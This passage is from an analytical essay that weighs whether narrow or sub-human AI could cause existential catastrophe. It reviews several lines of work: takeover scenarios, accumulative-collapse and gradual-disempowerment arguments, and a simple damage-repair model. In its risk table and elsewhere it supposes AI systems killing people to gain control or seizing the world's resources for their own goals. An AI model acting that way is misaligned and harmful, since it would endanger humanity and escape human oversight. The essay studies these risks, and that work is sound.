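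They don't estimate the size of the effect either. Their diagram links AI to six sources of risk and shows tension between states affecting five of them, but they call any conclusion about size "speculative at best". At least one link, through carbon emissions, looks weak. They cite an estimate that training a single language model produced 300,000 kg of carbon dioxide. A thousand such models would add less than a thousandth of 1% to the more than 35 billion tonnes that people emit each year, although AI's energy use has grown a lot since.

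Suppose five dangers each have a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and AI raises each chance to 1.1%. AI then adds about half a percentage point of risk. Ord estimates the risk from misaligned AI at 10%, which is 20 times as much. Even if the indirect argument is entirely correct, most of the risk could still come from much more capable systems.

Someone who accepts the argument might also prefer to work on the other dangers directly. Ord noted in 2020 that the international convention against biological weapons had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. More money for such work might reduce the risk of pandemics more than any change to social media. In the example above, removing AI's contribution to all five dangers would achieve about as much as halving one of them. Working on AI makes most sense if one measure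 can reduce several dangers. Easing the rivalry between states over AI might do this, but correcting false claims about vaccines probably wouldn't, since it would mostly help with pandemics.

### Catastrophes that narrow AI might cause directly

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, describe several dozen ways AI could cause human extinction or end civilisation. They sort these by how powerful the AI is and by whose actions lead to the disaster. The second distinction helps to target preventive measures, for example at careless operators, terrorists, companies that gamble for profit, or the AI system itself.

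| Level of AI | Abilities | Examples of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI of 2018 | Playing games, driving cars | An accident in critical infrastructure; use in dangerous biotechnology |
| Narrow AI expected soon | Controlling robots and drones, with some use of language | Swarms of killer drones; a wrong command to a robot army |
| Young AI | Slightly above human level and able to improve itself | An AI kills people to gain control of the world |
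| Mature AI | Control of the Earth, and later of more distant places | An AI pursues a goal that leaves no room for people; two AIs fight a war |

One of their examples of narrow AI is an advanced computer virus. It would surpass people at finding security flaws and writing deceptive emails, and could adapt to many kinds of hardware, but it would have no general intelligence. If it reached the controls of nuclear weapons, infecting a few machines might be enough to cause a global catastrophe. If it took over billions of sophisticated autonomous robots, Turchin and Denkenberger think it might cause human extinction.

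GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, already has the main skill this virus would need, so the example is now a weaker reason to worry about narrow systems in particular.

The worst outcomes also require machines that people have not yet built or connected. Nobody owns billions of autonomous robots, and governments can keep nuclear controls off any network that a virus might reach. Turchin and Denkenberger leave the relative probability of their scenarios to future work, but they expect the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when AI gains global power. That period starts at about human level on their scale, so they include narrow AI but don't think it poses most of the danger.

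### Many smaller harms and one shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a goal of its own. In an accumulative one, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until a shock it could once have withstood leads to permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

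She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, fake images and personalised propaganda have made reasoned public debate nearly impossible. Criminals control networks of household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies and dictatorships both watch their citizens closely, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival American and Chinese blocs.

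Society still functions at this stage, but it can no longer absorb a large shock. The collapse then unfolds in six steps:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents.
2. The blackouts cause a financial crash, because AI-driven manipulation had already made markets unstable.
3. Protests and riots spread. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order.
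4. AI systems that used to make minor errors make worse ones in the unusual conditions, which disrupts hospitals and communications.
5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response.
6. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

Some of the AI in this story is quite capable, though no single system takes over. New jobs never appear in large numbers because AI systems handle their own maintenance, improvement and even creative development. Systems that can do this would meet some definitions of human-level AI. Other parts of the story, such as surveillance and fake images, require much less capable systems. Kasirzadeh distinguishes accumulative from decisive catastrophes mainly by how they unfold, so an accumulative catastrophe could involve very capable AI. She also accepts that an extremely powerful narrow system might cause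 a decisive one.

The last step is the hardest to defend, because civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points out that COVID-19 began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, since trade and employment in most countries recovered within a few years.

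*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, notes that researchers have argued that a collapse with no recovery is possible but extremely unlikely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people live in many places and in very different conditions, so even a global disaster would not automatically kill or disable them all. It says an argument for extinction therefore has to explain why attempts to stop the disaster, survive it and adapt to it would all fail. Kasirzadeh explains in some detail why governments fail to stop the crisis, but says much less about why the survivors could never rebuild. If the wars in the final step are nuclear, they might explain this, but then AI would mainly be a risk factor for nuclear war.

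### Whether damage outpaces repair

Small harms don't automatically add up, because people repair some of the damage each year. Suppose D is the total damage to society's resilience on a scale from 0 to 100. AI adds d points a year, and people repair a fraction r of whatever damage exists:

D(next year) = D + d − rD

Damage (D) stops growing when repairs equal new harm, which happens at D = d/r, where d is the harm added each year and r is the share of existing damage repaired each year. If AI adds 3 points a year and people repair 10% of the damage each year, damage levels off at 30. If they repair only 4%, it levels off at 75. Suppose a large shock would destroy society once damage passes 50. A society that repairs 10% never reaches that point, while one that repairs 4% reaches it after about 27 years.

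After the first decade, the two societies would have about 20 and 25 points of damage. Researchers would struggle to tell which path a society was on, especially because nobody has a reliable way to measure resilience on such a scale.

In these terms, Kasirzadeh's most important claim is that accumulated harm reduces the rate of repair. For example, if propaganda stops voters agreeing on what has gone wrong, they will find it harder to fix anything else. The share of its damage that a society repairs each year might then fall from 10% to 4%, even if the direct harm AI does each year doesn't increase. This effect makes the accumulative view more plausible than it would be if harms simply added up.

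Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, develops a similar argument in which AI causes several kinds of harm, the harms interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of the parts, and the total is large enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Bales wants to show only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and compares the exercise to NASA engineers listing the ways a space mission could fail. To focus on the worst cases, Bales sets aside possibilities such as AI helping cyber defenders more than attackers. This is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but it can't show how likely they are. Bales also assumes that AI will equal or exceed human performance on many tasks, so this isn't an argument about weak AI either.

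Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual catastrophe leave out the ways people fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. The European Union, with its stronger job protection and welfare systems, may also absorb a wave of unemployment better than the United States. A single worldwide slide into collapse therefore seems less likely than a mixture of outcomes, including backlash, reform and violent conflict.

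Jedlička exaggerates in saying that Kasirzadeh considers only feedback that makes matters worse. Kasirzadeh's diagram of an accumulative catastrophe uses a zigzag line to show partial recoveries, and she lists the limits of self-correction as an open question. But Jedlička's main criticism stands, because nobody in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario resists successfully.

Resistance doesn't guarantee safety. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and a violent struggle over AI could do great damage. Jedlička also warns of survivorship bias. People in a civilisation that has always recovered may overestimate how reliable recovery is, because if it had ever failed to recover, nobody would be left to study the question.

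### How gradual disempowerment depends on capable AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that needs no shock at all. People could slowly lose their influence over society even if every AI system did what its owner asked. The argument has five steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on human work and cooperation.
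2. AI offers firms and governments a cheaper or better alternative, and competition pushes them to use it.
3. As they come to need people less, people lose influence over them.
4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep it in others.
5. If this continues, people permanently lose the ability to command resources or shape events, which would be an existential catastrophe.

The economy is the clearest case. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Firms mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, most people would lose those wages, and unless governments redistributed the profits, firms would have less reason to produce what people need.

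States might similarly come to depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also ignore its citizens. Paying them an income to protect them economically could weaken them politically, because they would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

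The argument about culture is that harmful ideas have so far needed human followers, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and hostile character called Sydney. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies could then imitate the character after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass between AI systems, although people did much of the spreading and little harm resulted.

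The word "gradual" describes the pace of this process and gives little indication of how capable the AI is. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to become more competitive than people in almost all of society's functions. In their illustrative model of the economy, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero, and wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. AI that can do all this has passed human level by most definitions, so a human-level capability threshold would include it. It also has to be cheap enough to replace workers. Google DeepMind leaves gradual disempowerment out of its plan because it is a structural risk, not because of how capable the AI is.

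The process could begin with much weaker AI. A government that automated part of its police force would depend less on the loyalty of officers, even if its software could do nothing else. But Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies that still rely on people eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs. While essential work requires people, they can strike, refuse orders or rebel. The loss of influence becomes permanent when AI replaces nearly all human work, and that part of the argument assumes the most capable AI.

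### The case that existential risk requires general abilities

The best argument for the human-level threshold also depends on the permanence of the harm. People respond to disasters by isolating the sick, shutting down machines, moving elsewhere and rebuilding. Anything that caused an existential catastrophe would have to defeat these responses all over the world, including some that nobody had predicted. A system with one skill could do terrible damage but couldn't adapt when people found a way around it, whereas a system that could automate innovation might stay ahead of them by inventing new technologies and plans as circumstances changed. On this view, existential risk from AI probably requires fairly general abilities.

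This reasoning works best for a misaligned system acting alone, since people who misuse AI can supply the abilities the AI lacks. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people can struggle to control quite limited systems if they use them widely or connect them to important decisions. Losing control of a limited system could cause a disaster, but showing that the disaster would be existential requires a further argument.

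A permanent dictatorship may need less innovation than extinction would. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research by Steven Feldstein, who found AI surveillance in every major region, under governments ranging from closed autocracies to advanced democracies. Facial recognition and software that searches private messages could help a government find its opponents before they organised, and neither requires human-level AI.

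Today's surveillance tools could help a dictatorship last longer, but surveillance alone wouldn't make it permanent. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to run their security forces, and those people can refuse orders or stage a coup. To remove that danger completely, a ruler would need machines that could replace soldiers, police officers and the workers who keep the machines running, which would probably require AI that matched people at a wide range of jobs.

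### If more capable AI arrives first

Human-level AI might arrive before slow harms finish accumulating. Turchin and Denkenberger relied on a 2017 survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years. On that forecast, smaller harms had decades to build up. By 2026, some serious people thought AGI had already arrived, and others expected it in about ten years. Either date is before Kasirzadeh's scenario takes place. In the calculation above, even the society that repaired little of its damage took 27 years to reach the danger level.

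If human-level AI comes first, an accumulative catastrophe caused only by weaker systems becomes less likely. The harms from weaker systems would still matter, because they would affect how well people handled the more capable ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give the example of an arms race in which states or companies neglect safety to get ahead. If the competitors were still neglecting safety when they built a human-level system, the result could be catastrophic. Bales similarly argues that getting through even a short period of interacting harms well might be important.

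More capable AI could also speed up repair, by finding security flaws before criminals do or helping governments manage a crisis. Its effect would depend largely on who controls it and what they want, so it could stop harm from accumulating or make it accumulate much faster.

### Evidence and modelling from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has clarified the accumulative view but has done little to show that it is true. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on AI's systemic environmental risks, identifies ways failures could spread. A biased result from one model can become the input for others, and systems that share technology can make the damage worse. It also warns that using AI to optimise essential systems could make them less resilient. These mechanisms are plausible, but identifying them doesn't show how often such failures would happen or whether people could contain them.

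Kasirzadeh called for computer simulations of how AI's harms interact. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) takes a step toward this with flowcharts of six risks, including gradual loss of control. Each flowchart traces a path from an initial hazard to the eventual harm, which helps people see where they could intervene, but it does not estimate how likely each step is. Chin also counts several million deaths as catastrophic, so the harm at the end of a path could fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

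*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, an October 2026 position paper, argues that harm can build up through repeated use of AI even if no single event breaks a rule. It presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence. It also treats accumulative risks as a separate category that deserves attention alongside existential risks, so it gives little support to the idea that accumulative risks lead to existential ones.

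The evidence on disinformation is more direct, but mixed. Language models can write about as persuasively as people, but research that Bales cites suggests that disinformation campaigns probably had little effect on election results up to early 2025. The effects could be larger now, since newer models may be more persuasive. Still, the research shows that a harmful ability may not produce harm on the same scale once other people, news sources and institutions respond.

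This justifies further research, but it is weak evidence that AI below human level could cause an existential catastrophe. Supporters of the accumulative view would need to show that AI's harms make each other worse, that societies are becoming slower to repair the damage, and that recovery would eventually become impossible. For gradual disempowerment, they could start with measures Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as AI's share of national income and the proportion of major business decisions that AI systems make.

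Sceptics often point to recoveries from a single shock, such as the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million but did not destroy it. They would need evidence that societies also recover when several such shocks happen together and the organisations leading the recovery depend on the AI systems that have failed. Those who think existential risk requires general AI would also have to explain why people using several narrow AI tools could not do irreversible damage.

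Recovery times could provide evidence for either side. Ecologists have found that lakes and other natural systems sometimes recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Researchers could look for the same pattern in hospitals, power grids and financial markets by comparing recovery times after similar failures before and after these systems came to rely on AI.
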